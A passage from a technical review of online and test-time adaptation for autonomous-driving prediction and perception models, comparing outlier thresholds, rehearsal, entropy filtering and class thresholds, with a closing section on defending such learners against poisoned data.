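The full method reduced the error by 18%, and the basic Kalman-style update accounts for 86% of that reduction. Choosing the number of updates by the size of the error lowered it from 2.157 to 2.122, but using every sample twice lowered it to 2.136. The difference between the two results is 0.014, or less than 1%, while the standard deviation of the squared error was about 1.9, more than a hundred times as large. All the rules ran on the same kind of data, so a small advantage could still be consistent, but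 Abuduweili and Liu report no statistical test of it.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of skipping, which would require running the same rule with and without the upper threshold. The random rule skips 0.1% of the samples too, but it also chooses at random which samples count twice. The whole advantage of the proposed rule could therefore come from giving extra weight to moderately hard samples.

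Smoothing P over time excludes no data and did almost as well. Abuduweili and Liu introduced it to reduce instability from anomalous data, and with one update per sample it gave an error of 2.123. Their full method, which combines this smoothing with the none/one/two rule and momentum, gave 2.092. Momentum averages successive parameter changes and made almost no difference on its own.

The test was also small for evaluating a rule that skips about one sample in a thousand. If each recording lasted a minute at ten samples a second, the ten test recordings would contain 6,000 samples, and the rule would skip about six of them. The ten validation recordings would have only about six errors above the 99.9th percentile, so a few unusual moments could shift the threshold considerably.

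Abuduweili and Liu give no separate results for hard braking, near-collisions or any other rare event. They define a robust algorithm as one that adapts without large transient errors, but the results they report are averages. Their data include a category for deceleration, but it starts at 0.5 m/s², so it groups a driver easing off the accelerator with one making an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

Computing speed is also a practical limit. Adapting 12,480 parameters took 0.41 seconds per sample on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, four times too slow to handle ten samples a second. Abuduweili and Liu say that the method can run in real time if the number of parameters isn't too large.

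### Why the prediction horizon matters

A threshold at the 99.9th percentile skips 3.6 seconds of motion an hour for each tracked car, or 36 samples at ten samples a second. A vehicle that tracks ten cars at once skips a total of 36 seconds of motion an hour.

The rule skips different seconds of driving depending on how far ahead the model predicts before the algorithm measures the error. If a model expects a car to hold its speed and the driver brakes at a constant rate a, the car falls short of its predicted position by ½at² after t seconds. By contrast, if the tracking software mistakenly jumps to a car in the next lane, the recorded position moves by about 4 metres at once, however far ahead the model was predicting.

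| Time from prediction to measurement | Error from braking at 8 m/s² | Error from a jump to the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.04 m | 4 m |
| 0.3 seconds | 0.36 m | 4 m |
| 1 second | 4 m | 4 m |
| 3 seconds | 36 m | 4 m |

At 0.1 seconds, the tracking fault causes an error 100 times as large as the error from hard braking, so a threshold between the two would exclude the fault and let the model learn from the braking. At one second, the errors are equal. At three seconds, a threshold that excluded the fault would also exclude the braking.

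Abuduweili and Liu's rule uses the error one step ahead. They don't state the sampling rate, but the US-101 recordings normally have ten positions a second, which would make a step 0.1 seconds. They predict position, so the first row of the table applies. The earlier example of a 4-metre error measured the error after one second, so the rule as published is better at separating tracking faults from hard braking than that example might suggest.

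Even at one step, the rule could skip hard braking if ordinary predictions were accurate enough. If errors along the lane were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2 centimetres, the 99.9th percentile of their size would be about 4 centimetres. With noisier data, the threshold would be higher and the rule wouldn't skip hard braking. Abuduweili and Liu don't give the threshold in metres, so we can't tell which applied in their test.

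A collision can cause a much larger one-step error. If an impact takes 10 metres per second off a car's speed within 0.1 seconds, the car ends up about half a metre short of where it would have been at constant speed. This is more than 12 times the error from hard braking, so a threshold that keeps hard-braking data may exclude data from the crash.

A one-step filter can also miss most of a tracking fault. The error is large when the software jumps to the wrong car and again when it jumps back, so the filter can skip those two jumps. In between, the software may follow the wrong car smoothly, so the one-step errors could be small and the model would learn from another driver's movements.

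A longer horizon also makes ordinary errors larger, which raises a threshold set from validation percentiles. But errors from unexpected manoeuvres keep growing with the horizon, while the error from a tracking jump stays the same size. At longer horizons, the largest 0.1% of errors will therefore contain more manoeuvres and fewer faults.

### Later work on adaptive prediction

The error horizon also affects how much a model can learn. *Online Adaptation of Neural Network Models by Modified Extended Kalman Filter* (Wang, Hu and Liu, 2021) applies the same kind of update to a predictor for busy junctions. One network predicts which gap in traffic a driver is aiming for, and a second predicts the path into it. Only the second adapts online, because the driver's intention becomes clear too late to update the first.

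At each step, the algorithm compares the last few observed positions with its earlier prediction of them. A longer comparison contains more information, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction*, explain that it also makes the feedback older, so the driver's behavior may have changed since. The best length in the 2021 experiments was two or three steps, or 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. This is also short enough that a tracking jump causes a much larger error than hard braking does.

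Wang and colleagues trained the model at an intersection and tested it both there and at a roundabout. With three steps of feedback, adaptation reduced the error over the next three steps (0.3 seconds) by 20% at the intersection and 28% at the roundabout. Over the full three-second prediction, the error barely changed. The longer prediction matters more for an emergency stop, because 0.3 seconds of warning that the car in front will brake leaves little time to respond.

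Neither paper's algorithm skips large errors, so online adaptation can improve short-term prediction without skipping them. However, the data were fairly favourable. A drone recorded the traffic from above, which probably avoids many of the faults that occur when other cars block the view of a vehicle's own sensors.

*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that large errors often reflect real manoeuvres. Guo and Su measured errors over whole predicted paths, using two predictors and three datasets, and found that the errors fell into a low group and a high group. On the NGSIM highway data, the high group made up 5.9% of the errors with one predictor and 19.2% with the other, and periods of high error corresponded to manoeuvres such as lane changes and merging.

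A single threshold would affect the two groups very unequally. If the high-error group made up 5.9% of the data and produced all of the largest 0.1% of errors, the filter would skip 1.7% of that group and none of the easy driving. The model would then miss manoeuvres at 17 times the overall skip rate. This calculation applies to errors over a whole path, and Guo and Su's results don't show whether one-step errors form the same two groups.

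Guo and Su argue against a fixed threshold for a related reason. The usual size of an error changes as a vehicle moves from dense city traffic to a highway, so a threshold that suits one will be too strict or too loose for the other. Their detector first estimates which group the current error belongs to, and then adds up evidence that conditions have changed:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + evidence from the current error)

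An error counts as positive evidence if it fits changed conditions better than normal ones, and as negative evidence otherwise. The detector keeps a running total of this evidence, S, and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold that depends on the group. For example, suppose each strange error adds 2, each normal error subtracts 0.5, and the threshold is 6. A single strange error raises S from zero to 2, and four normal errors bring it back to zero. Three strange errors in a row raise S to 6 and trigger the alarm.

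Guo and Su's detector found changes 30% to 40% sooner than a version with a single error distribution, at a similar rate of false alarms, in simulations where the two groups alternated in ways the researchers consider closest to real driving. But they created the changed conditions by altering recorded paths to make predictions worse, so the tests don't show how the detector would respond to natural rare events. The detector also only raises an alarm, and they leave how the vehicle should respond to future work.

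### When the learning model controls the vehicle

In the US-101 and junction experiments, the vehicles had already driven the recorded paths, so a bad prediction couldn't cause a crash. *Locally Weighted Regression Pseudo-Rehearsal for Online Learning of Vehicle Dynamics* (Williams, Goldfain and colleagues, 2019) reports both tests on recorded data and closed-loop tests, in which the model's output controlled the vehicle. The experiments used AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale car for research on fast autonomous driving, and a simulation of it.

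The network predicts how the car will accelerate, turn and roll for a given steering and throttle command. A controller uses about 6 million of these predictions a second to compare possible manoeuvres and choose the commands. If the network wrongly predicts that the tyres will grip in a fast turn, the controller may take the turn too fast.

The simplest way to adapt such a network is to keep the last 10 to 20 seconds of data and repeatedly adjust the parameters to reduce the error on that data. Williams and colleagues compared these plain gradient updates with leaving the network unchanged and with a method that also rehearses earlier driving. Apart from the laps completed, the figures in the table are mean squared errors. They combine quantities in different units, so they can be compared only within a row.

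| Test | No adaptation | Plain gradient updates | Updates with rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 slow clockwise laps, while learning | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Anticlockwise laps, after learning stopped | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Five fast laps on a muddy track | 2.11 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| A full day of driving in the field | 3.18 | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| Simulated driving under the model's control | 1.84 | 2.49 | 0.65 |
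| Laps completed in that simulation, out of 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

While the model was learning from the clockwise laps, plain updates looked as good as rehearsal. But when the researchers stopped the learning and tested the model on counterclockwise laps, the plain version did worse than a model that had never adapted. It had become better at the turns it kept seeing and worse at the others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

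The consequences were much worse in the simulation, where Williams and colleagues ran five trials of up to ten laps with each method, at a target speed of 8 metres a second. With plain updates, the controller consistently failed after one lap, typically by taking a turn too fast and rolling the vehicle over. With rehearsal, it completed every lap and averaged 32.0 seconds a lap, compared with 34.8 without adaptation.

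Prediction error on the incoming data would not have revealed this danger. On the muddy track, where an expert drove and more than 10 kilograms of mud stuck to the 21-kilogram vehicle, plain updates had the lowest error. Plain updates also had slightly lower error than rehearsal over the full day of field driving, but Williams and colleagues let only the version with rehearsal control the car. This is a good reason to withhold an updated model until it passes a closed-loop test. It is also a reason not to treat Abuduweili and Liu's lower average error as evidence that their method would be stable in a vehicle.

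Filtering out observations with large errors would probably have done little to prevent the forgetting in the lap test. The model forgot because it was trained repeatedly on the same ordinary driving, most of which would pass the filter. In the simulation, a filter might even have blocked useful learning. The starting model came from the real vehicle and was very inaccurate for the simulated one, so a threshold based on its real-world errors could have rejected many of the observations needed to correct it.

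### How rehearsal stabilises learning

Rehearsal mixes old data with the new, so that learning from recent driving doesn't make the network worse at everything else. In basic rehearsal, the developer keeps the original training data for this purpose. Pseudo-rehearsal instead generates artificial examples, usually by feeding made-up inputs through the current network and treating its outputs as correct.

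This doesn't work well for a vehicle whose behaviour changes. If the road becomes muddy, the old outputs are wrong, and rehearsing them would train the network to predict dry-road behaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore get up-to-date outputs from a second model, made up of thousands of small linear models that each cover a narrow range of speeds, turns and commands. An update in one range has almost no effect on distant ones, so the second model can learn continuously without much forgetting. It is too slow for the controller, because each prediction takes over 50 times as many calculations as the network needs, but it is fast enough for rehearsal, which requires only tens or hundreds of predictions a second.

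At each update, the method takes a random batch of recent data. It also generates a batch of artificial inputs that resemble the original training data, which the developers had chosen to cover all the necessary manoeuvres. The second model supplies the outputs for these inputs. The method then calculates two gradients, one for the recent data and one for the artificial data, and combines them:

combined gradient = α × recent gradient + rehearsal gradient

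Here α is the largest number from 0 to 1 that keeps the combined gradient from pointing against the rehearsal gradient. If the gradient from the new data doesn't conflict with the rehearsal gradient, α is 1 and the new data have their full effect. Otherwise, the method reduces α until the update no longer worsens the network's performance on the rehearsed data.

For example, suppose the rehearsal gradient is (1, 0) and the recent gradient is (−4, 3). Adding them gives (−3, 3), which would make the network worse on the rehearsed driving. Multiplying the recent gradient by an α of 0.25 first makes the sum (0, 0.75), which removes the harmful part of the update while still letting the network learn something from the new data.

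Williams and colleagues added this constraint because a very large error on recent data could otherwise overwhelm the rehearsal. The constraint addresses the same danger as Abuduweili and Liu's upper threshold, but without excluding any observation. A near-collision that produced a very large error could still have its full effect on the network if learning from it didn't conflict with earlier driving.

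But the same applies to a faulty reading. If a broken sensor made the recent gradient (0, 100), it wouldn't conflict with the rehearsal gradient, so α would stay at 1. The method passes the combined gradient to Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each step and would probably limit a sudden jump. The rescaling also makes the constraint hold only approximately. Williams and colleagues didn't test the method with deliberately corrupted data, so their results show that rehearsal can prevent forgetting but not that it can replace a fault filter.

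Rehearsal also does little to preserve an event that was missing from the original training data. The event stays in the recent data for at most 20 seconds. The second model may retain it for longer, but the artificial inputs still resemble the original data, so rehearsal will rarely include anything like the new event. To preserve it, a developer would have to store the observation and add it to the data that determine the rehearsal inputs.

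### Limiting what can change

Another approach is to treat a series of large errors as evidence against the model. McKinnon and Schoellig (2018) took this approach in *Experience Recommendation for Long Term Safe Learning-based Model Predictive Control*, developing a controller for a 900-kilogram ground robot that repeatedly follows the same path while its load or the terrain changes.

The robot stores data from every earlier run. While the robot drives, the method uses each earlier run to predict the robot's most recent movements and counts the observations that fall more than three standard deviations from the prediction. If there are significantly more than chance would produce, it rejects the earlier run and keeps the new observations. With normally distributed errors and 100 recent observations, two outliers are enough to reject a run, because the probability of two or more by chance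 is about 3%, which is below the 5% limit.

If no earlier run fits, McKinnon and Schoellig's method removes data points ten at a time from the 50 that the controller's model uses. After five steps, the model would have no data and would return to its cautious starting assumptions, which have the widest margins for error. On an icy road, this method would discard the old data, whereas Abuduweili and Liu's threshold could keep the old model and discard new data that contradict it. A sensor fault could also make McKinnon and Schoellig's method discard old data, but the robot would then drive too cautiously instead of learning from the fault.

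A later method, described in *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (Tong, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), keeps its predictors fixed and learns online only how much weight to give each one. The paper combined predictors trained separately on driving in Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas, and in some tests added one based on traffic rules. Because the predictors are fixed, online updates can't erase what they learned in training, and a fault can at worst make the system rely on the wrong predictor for a while.

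After each observation, the method shifts weight towards the predictors that gave a higher probability to the car's actual position. In Pittsburgh, which none of the three predictors had trained on, the mixture predicted better than any single predictor and nearly as well as a model trained there. When Tong and colleagues changed the city three times during a test, the weights quickly moved to the best predictor for each city.

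This method never skips an observation, but it can nearly ignore one. Suppose a tracking fault puts a car 4 metres from every predicted position, and each predictor assumes a standard deviation of half a metre. All of them give the recorded position a probability of practically zero, with no meaningful difference between them, so the weights hardly change. A real event that far from every prediction would have equally little effect.

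Tong and colleagues also tried a version that learns from the distance between the actual and predicted positions. In one test, it gave most weight to the rule-based predictor, even though that predictor had the largest average error at the end of the predicted path. The rule-based predictor first estimates which lane the driver wants. It is usually right, but when it is wrong, its error at the end of the path is very large. The online feedback covered only the first time step, where choosing the wrong lane adds little error. Feedback over a short horizon makes it easier to tell hard braking from a tracking fault, but it can also miss rare failures that appear a few seconds later.

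## Experiments with camera models that skip uncertain images

Test-time adaptation updates a camera model on the unlabelled images it processes in use. Unlike a motion model, the camera model never receives the right answer, so most methods use its own confidence as a substitute, and many skip images for which its predictions are uncertain. Skipping these images has raised average accuracy in tests on artificially degraded photographs. But it discards far more data than the error thresholds in motion models do, and a half-hidden or unfamiliar road user can easily make a prediction uncertain.

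### Learning from the model's own confidence

The usual measure of indecision is entropy:

E = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability the model gives to a class, and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln C, if all C classes are equally likely.

In their survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe entropy as the basis of most current methods and credit its use to Tent, a 2021 method. For each batch of images, Tent classifies the images, computes the entropy of its predictions, calculates how each adjustable parameter affects that entropy, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. Tent adjusts only the parameters that rescale and shift signals inside the network, which make up less than 1% of the total. Fog or camera noise distorts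 these signals, so correcting them can help the model recognise objects it already knows.

Lowering the entropy makes the model more confident, whether or not it is right. With two classes, let p be the probability of the leading class and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) its lead over the other. If an update could act directly on z, a step of size s would give

new z = z + s × z × p(1 − p)

The added term is positive whenever z is, so each update makes the leading class more probable. Suppose the model gives a pedestrian a 60% chance of being a cyclist. With s at 1, ten updates on the same image raise this to 90%, although the model has received no new evidence. The same parameters are used for every other image, so the model may also become more likely to mistake the next pedestrian for a cyclist.

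Errors of this kind can spread until the model is useless. *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) ran Tent on one image at a time and found that the model soon predicted the same class for every image. It traced the collapse to updates on a few early images with high entropy. Tent updates a model to lower the entropy of its predictions, and a model that always gives the same confident answer scores very well on that measure.

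### What EATA skips

EATA was an early and influential attempt to prevent this by skipping uncertain images. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) first adapted a model on different portions of a test set, sorted by entropy. Images with low entropy helped most, and those with very high entropy could make the model worse. They attribute the harm to the model's unreliable predictions on high-entropy images, which lead to unreliable updates.

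EATA therefore multiplies each image's effect on the update by a weight:

weight = exp(E₀ − E) if E < E₀

weight = 0 if E ≥ E₀

The threshold E₀ is 0.4 × ln C, or 40% of the maximum entropy. With 1,000 classes this is 2.76, and the weight rises from 1 just below the threshold to nearly 16 for an image with zero entropy.

EATA also skips an image if the model's prediction for it closely resembles the average of recent predictions, because the update would add little. It reduces forgetting by penalising changes to the parameters that matter most on ordinary images. Without this penalty, EATA did about as well on degraded images but much worse on clean ones, so the entropy filter doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Williams and colleagues' simulated car had a similar problem, because ordinary data made it forget.

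### A clear car and a half-hidden wheelchair user

Suppose a model sorts cropped images of road users into cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and the right label for a wheelchair user is "pedestrian". With three classes, the maximum entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, so EATA's threshold is 0.44.

The model receives an image of a car in plain view and assigns a probability of 0.96 to car and 0.02 each to pedestrian and cyclist. The entropy is 0.039 + 0.078 + 0.078, or about 0.20, which is low enough for EATA to use the image. The next image shows a wheelchair user half hidden behind a parked van. The visible wheel looks like part of a bicycle, and the model assigns 0.50 to pedestrian, 0.35 to cyclist and 0.15 to car. The entropy is 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.285, or about 1.00, so EATA skips the image.

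The third row of the table shows what happens if the model confidently mistakes another wheelchair user for a cyclist.

| Image | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Entropy | EATA's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear car | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Half-hidden wheelchair user | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wheelchair user mistaken for a cyclist | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.28 |

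The filter drops the image of the half-hidden wheelchair user, which the model had classified correctly, and so prevents an update that would have raised the probability of "pedestrian". It keeps the image of the wheelchair user whom the model confidently misclassified as a cyclist, with the same weight as the image of the clearly visible car. Updating on that mistake further raises the probability of "cyclist" for wheelchair users.

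The number of classes, C, also affects how strict the filter is. If the model splits its probability evenly among n classes, the image passes only if n is less than C to the power of 0.4. With 1,000 classes, an image can pass with an even split among as many as 15. With eight classes the limit is two, and with three no even split passes. A developer who kept the 0.4 setting when moving from a large photograph collection to a short list of road users would therefore make the filter much stricter.

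### How much skipping gained and how much it discarded

Niu and colleagues tested EATA mainly on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives their results for one kind of noise at two strengths.

| Method | Error, moderate noise | Images used | Error, severe noise | Images used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
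| Every image (as in Tent) | 45.3% | 100% | 71.6% | 100% |
| With entropy weights and threshold | 43.0% | 76% | 65.7% | 53% |
| Also skipping similar images | 42.6% | 58% | 65.0% | 38% |

Under severe noise, the entropy rule reduced the error by 5.9 percentage points. Adaptation itself reduced the error much more, from 97.8% in the unadapted model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping images, because the rule also gives extra weight to every image it keeps. The experiment with images sorted by entropy is better evidence that leaving out the most uncertain ones helps.

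Niu and colleagues then varied the threshold from 20% to 55% of the maximum entropy. Accuracy was highest at 40% to 50%. They explain that too strict a threshold leaves the model too few images to learn from, and one that is too loose lets in harmful updates.

The entropy rule skipped 24% of images under moderate noise and 47% under severe noise. It therefore discards the most images in the worst conditions, when the model most needs to adapt.

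Other researchers found even higher skip rates. In *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation*, Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues (2023) used the same 40% setting with a different version of the network and kept fewer than 13,000 of 50,000 images, or 26%. Seto and colleagues found that EATA used about 20% of ImageNet-C images under severe noise. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar test with small images in ten classes, it used just under two-thirds. A rule that skips 74% of images discards 740 times the share that a 99.9th-percentile threshold would, such as the one Abuduweili and Liu suggest for motion models. Most of what it rejects is ordinary data that is difficult for the model, so it can't be filtering out only rare faults.

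Skipping uncertain images makes adaptation more stable. When Niu and colleagues mixed all 15 kinds of severe damage, accuracy was 18.0% without adaptation, 2.3% with Tent and 26.6% with the full version of EATA. When they applied the kinds one after another without resetting the model, Tent's accuracy fell to zero after the first three, while EATA's remained good. EATA's results reflect both skipping and its penalty on changing important parameters.

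SAR, a 2023 successor that Niu also worked on, keeps the entropy filter and adds protection against bad updates that pass it. It looks for parameters at which a small change in any direction would raise the entropy only slightly:

minimise over θ: the highest entropy at θ + Δ, for any Δ of length r or less

A single bad update should then do less damage. When Mounsaveng and colleagues tested the methods on one image at a time, SAR reached 33.9% accuracy and Tent 23.9%. But both reached only 0.14% with a network that normalises its signals using statistics from each batch. The filter could not prevent this, because one image gives a poor estimate of those statistics.

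### Why low entropy doesn't mean a reliable prediction

Entropy measures how undecided a model is, but an undecided model may be right and a confident one may be wrong. The wheelchair example shows the filter failing in both ways. DeYO, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024, still skips images but adds a second test to address this problem. According to Maharana and colleagues, it alters each image, measures how much the predicted probability changes, and uses the difference to choose which images to learn from. A clear car and a confidently misread wheelchair user have the same entropy, but altering the images might affect the two predictions differently.

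Maharana and colleagues also report Lee and colleagues' theoretical argument that entropy is of limited use as a measure of confidence, particularly when conditions keep changing. But they leave DeYO out of their benchmark comparisons, so the survey doesn't show how much DeYO's second test improves on EATA or SAR.

Another reason for caution is that correcting a model's overconfidence can change which images EATA skips. Mounsaveng and colleagues found that all three of their networks were overconfident, and corrected this by dividing the class scores by 1.2 before converting them to probabilities. In the three-class example, a prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39, low enough to pass the threshold of 0.44. After the correction, the probabilities are about 0.85, 0.08 and 0.08 and the entropy is 0.53, so EATA would skip the same image even though the model's first choice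 hasn't changed.

This sensitivity may matter in practice. With one of the three networks and batches of 16 images, combining the correction with entropy filtering gave only 26.9% accuracy, while combining it with a method that gives more weight to rare classes gave 46.4%. Mounsaveng and colleagues suspect that the correction changed the entropies enough to require a new threshold.

### Giving difficult images less weight

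Seto and colleagues object that skipping leaves much of the data unused and slows adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, EATA used only about half of the first 2,000 images. They also warn that, depending on the order of the images, the model could skip every image of a class, although they don't measure how often this happens.

Their method, REALM, replaces the cut-off with a gradual reduction. Seto and colleagues show that EATA in effect stops counting entropy above the threshold, so reducing it brings no benefit and the image causes no update. REALM uses a loss that keeps rising, but more and more slowly. From their formula, the weight of an image relative to one with no entropy is

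weight = [1 + E/(λ(2 − α))]^(α/2 − 1)

where λ sets the scale and α the shape. REALM learns both as it adapts. In the ImageNet-C tests, λ starts at EATA's threshold and α at 0.15. With these starting values, the clear car in the three-class example has a weight of 0.82 and the half-hidden wheelchair user 0.48. The wheelchair user therefore counts 58% as much as the car, instead of nothing. REALM does keep EATA's rule for skipping images with similar predictions.

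The table gives average accuracy when the models adapted to one image at a time.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 67.3% | 30.6% |
| SAR | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| EATA | 73.3% | 36.5% |
| REALM | 77.5% | 37.8% |

REALM beat EATA by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.3 on ImageNet-C, which is fairly good evidence that difficult images contain useful information on average. The advantage depends on the network, though. On one kind of image damage, REALM did best with both convolutional networks tested, but SAR beat it 41.0% to 36.4% with one transformer (a newer type of network), and EATA beat it 38.5% to 36.0% with another.

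Reducing the weight of uncertain images does not reduce the influence of confident mistakes. REALM also gives the image of the wheelchair user mistaken for a cyclist the same weight as the clear image of the car, so the update still reinforces the error.

### Different thresholds for different classes

A single threshold also makes sense only if confidence means the same thing for every class. If a model is usually 90% confident about cars and 60% confident about riders, a threshold of 80% will keep most car predictions and few rider predictions, even if both are equally accurate.

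*Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Object Detection with Adaptive Monitoring and Randomized Restoration* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents AMROD, a method for updating models that locate and label objects in street scenes. AMROD runs two copies of the model, a "teacher" and a "student", and uses the teacher's more confident detections as labels to train the student. The teacher's parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's, which makes its labels steadier.

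Leaving out a label can do more harm here than skipping an image, because training a standard detector of this kind treats unlabelled regions as background. If the teacher detects a half-hidden wheelchair user with confidence below the threshold, the label is left out and the student may learn to treat the person as background.

AMROD gives each class its own threshold and adjusts it after every image that contains the class:

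new threshold = β × old threshold + (1 − β) × ε × √(average confidence for the class)

Cao and colleagues got the best results in their tests with β set to 0.95 and ε to 1.3. If the average confidence is 0.36 for cars and 0.25 for riders, the thresholds move gradually towards 0.78 and 0.65. Fixed upper and lower limits stop the thresholds from drifting too far.

Cao and colleagues tested this on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with eight classes of object. They added five kinds of artificial damage to the images, including fog, snow and motion blur, and ran the model through the full set ten times. They scored it by mean average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, averaged over the classes.

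| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 16.4 |
| AMROD with a fixed threshold of 0.9 | 27.7 |
| AMROD with a fixed threshold of 0.8 | 28.2 |
| AMROD with a fixed threshold of 0.7 | 28.5 |
| AMROD with class thresholds, using every image | 29.0 |
| AMROD with class thresholds, skipping some images | 29.2 |

Class thresholds raised the score by a modest 0.5 points over the best fixed threshold. Lower fixed thresholds scored better throughout the range tested, so accepting less confident labels helped.

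AMROD still skips about 20% of images, but for a different reason. It compares the teacher's average confidence in the current image with a running average and pauses updates if the ratio falls outside a range of about 0.77 to 1.3. This can exclude the first moments of a sudden change, such as entering a tunnel. But the running average includes the skipped images, so updates resume on their own. If confidence falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and stays there, AMROD skips two images and resumes on the third. A fixed error threshold, like the one in the icy-road example, could keep rejecting data indefinitely.

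The small average gain from skipping includes larger gains and losses on particular kinds of image damage. In a shorter test with 12 kinds of damage, skipping raised the average score from 20.6 to 20.8, but the score on frost fell from 16.7 to 13.5 and the score on heavily compressed images rose from 13.9 to 17.2.

Separate thresholds for each class can't help a group without its own class. The eight classes in Cao and colleagues' test are person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. A wheelchair user would probably count as a person, and the threshold for "person" would depend mostly on people on foot.

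The rebalancing method that Mounsaveng and colleagues tested has the same limitation. It keeps every image and gives more weight to those whose predicted class has been rare so far. With the network for which Tent reached 24.2% accuracy, adding both rebalancing and entropy filtering raised accuracy to 45.8%. But rebalancing counts predicted classes, so a wheelchair user whom the model misclassifies as a cyclist is counted as a cyclist.

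### Research practice in 2026

Researchers now rarely rely on entropy filtering alone. Maharana and colleagues conclude that the reliable gains come from combining a training objective with a way to prevent forgetting, such as restoring some parameters to their original values. They find that filtering, by entropy or other means, closes most of the remaining gap. They also warn that the confidence these methods depend on is unreliable when conditions change severely.

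Some newer work they review explains why. LCoTTA, a 2025 analysis, shows that minimising entropy can make a model collapse even when entropy is a reliable guide for most images in a batch. In 2026, MGP traced damage to confident mistakes, whose updates interfere with those from reliable predictions. A filter that keeps only images the model is confident about would let these mistakes through, and an attacker could exploit this. CoDiRe, another 2026 method, takes guidance from a separate image-and-language model that doesn't change during adaptation. Like the second signal in the million-moment example, this gives the learner information from outside its own predictions.

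The survey's main driving comparison starts with a model trained on clear-weather street scenes and adapts it to real images of fog, night, rain and snow, repeating the sequence ten times. The model labels every pixel, and its score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over the classes.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Average |
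|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.2 | 40.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| Tent (2021) | 67.8 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA (2022) | 71.5 | 42.8 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 59.3 |
| Hybrid-TTA (2025) | 74.2 | 45.5 | 66.0 | 63.2 | 62.2 |

Tent made the model worse in all four conditions. Maharana and colleagues say this is because the network lacks the type of normalisation Tent was designed to adjust. CoTTA uses a teacher model and a student model, and randomly restores some parameters to their original values. Hybrid-TTA chooses for each image how to update the model, and has the best average in the comparison.

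These results give accuracy by weather and time of day, but not by class. Cao and colleagues also report their scores by type of damage or weather. None of the five works discussed in this section gives separate accuracy for wheelchair users or any other rare group of road users, though other papers may do so. Overall accuracy can't show how a filter affects these groups. If wheelchair users appeared in 50 of 50,000 test images and a filter reduced accuracy on those images from 60% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.06 points, whereas EATA and competing methods usually differ by at least a full point.

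The standard tests also leave out several features of real driving. Maharana and colleagues point out that the tests usually apply image damage in a fixed order and that every object belongs to a class the model already knows. On a road, consecutive frames show mostly the same kinds of object, so a model could adapt to a long line of cars just before a wheelchair user appears. Methods for handling objects outside the known classes are only beginning to appear, and the survey names DOCO (2026) as the first to combine them with continual adaptation.

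Most of these methods also have no equivalent of quarantine, because they process each image once and can't return to it, partly to save memory and protect privacy. Some store images for reuse, but how they choose those images can repeat the filter's bias. STAMP, for example, stores low-entropy images, so it would probably leave out the half-hidden wheelchair user too.

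## Security experiments: filtering against poisoned data

Poisoned data are training examples that someone plants to change a model's behaviour. Removing outliers works well against crude poisoning, but in several experiments attackers defeated it by making planted data resemble ordinary data. Data from a real near-collision still look unusual, so a filter can discard them while admitting a careful attack. Other defences check where data came from or limit how fast a model can change. They depend less on how unusual an event is, but they also have drawbacks.

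### How planted data can reach a learner

An attacker can poison a model by sending it new inputs, without access to its stored data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) assumes an attacker who can add data but can't change existing data. If a driving model updates on data from the road, anyone nearby could do this by broadcasting forged positions, putting up an altered sign or repeatedly braking for no reason in front of the vehicle. The record of the braking would be accurate, but it would still make the model overestimate how often drivers brake for no reason.

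Some attackers want to raise a model's average error, while others want it to fail only in particular cases. A backdoor, for example, might make the model fail whenever a certain sticker appears on a sign. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, point out that targeted attacks require less control over the training data. A developer who monitors only average error could also miss them.

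### How much damage a filter can prevent

Filtering relies on the assumption that planted examples must look different from the clean data to change a model much. A distance-based filter removes examples far from the average of their class. A loss-based filter removes examples that a model fits badly, much as Abuduweili and Liu's upper threshold skips large prediction errors.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated the most damage that any attack could do to a model protected by a given filter. Their approximate bound is

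worst loss ≤ minimum over θ of [clean loss + ε × largest loss of any example that passes the filter]

where ε is the amount of planted data relative to clean data. Suppose a model has a clean loss of 0.05, ε is 3%, and the worst example that can pass has a loss of 2. The bound is then at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 2, or 0.11. A stricter filter that reduced the 2 to 1 would lower this to 0.08.

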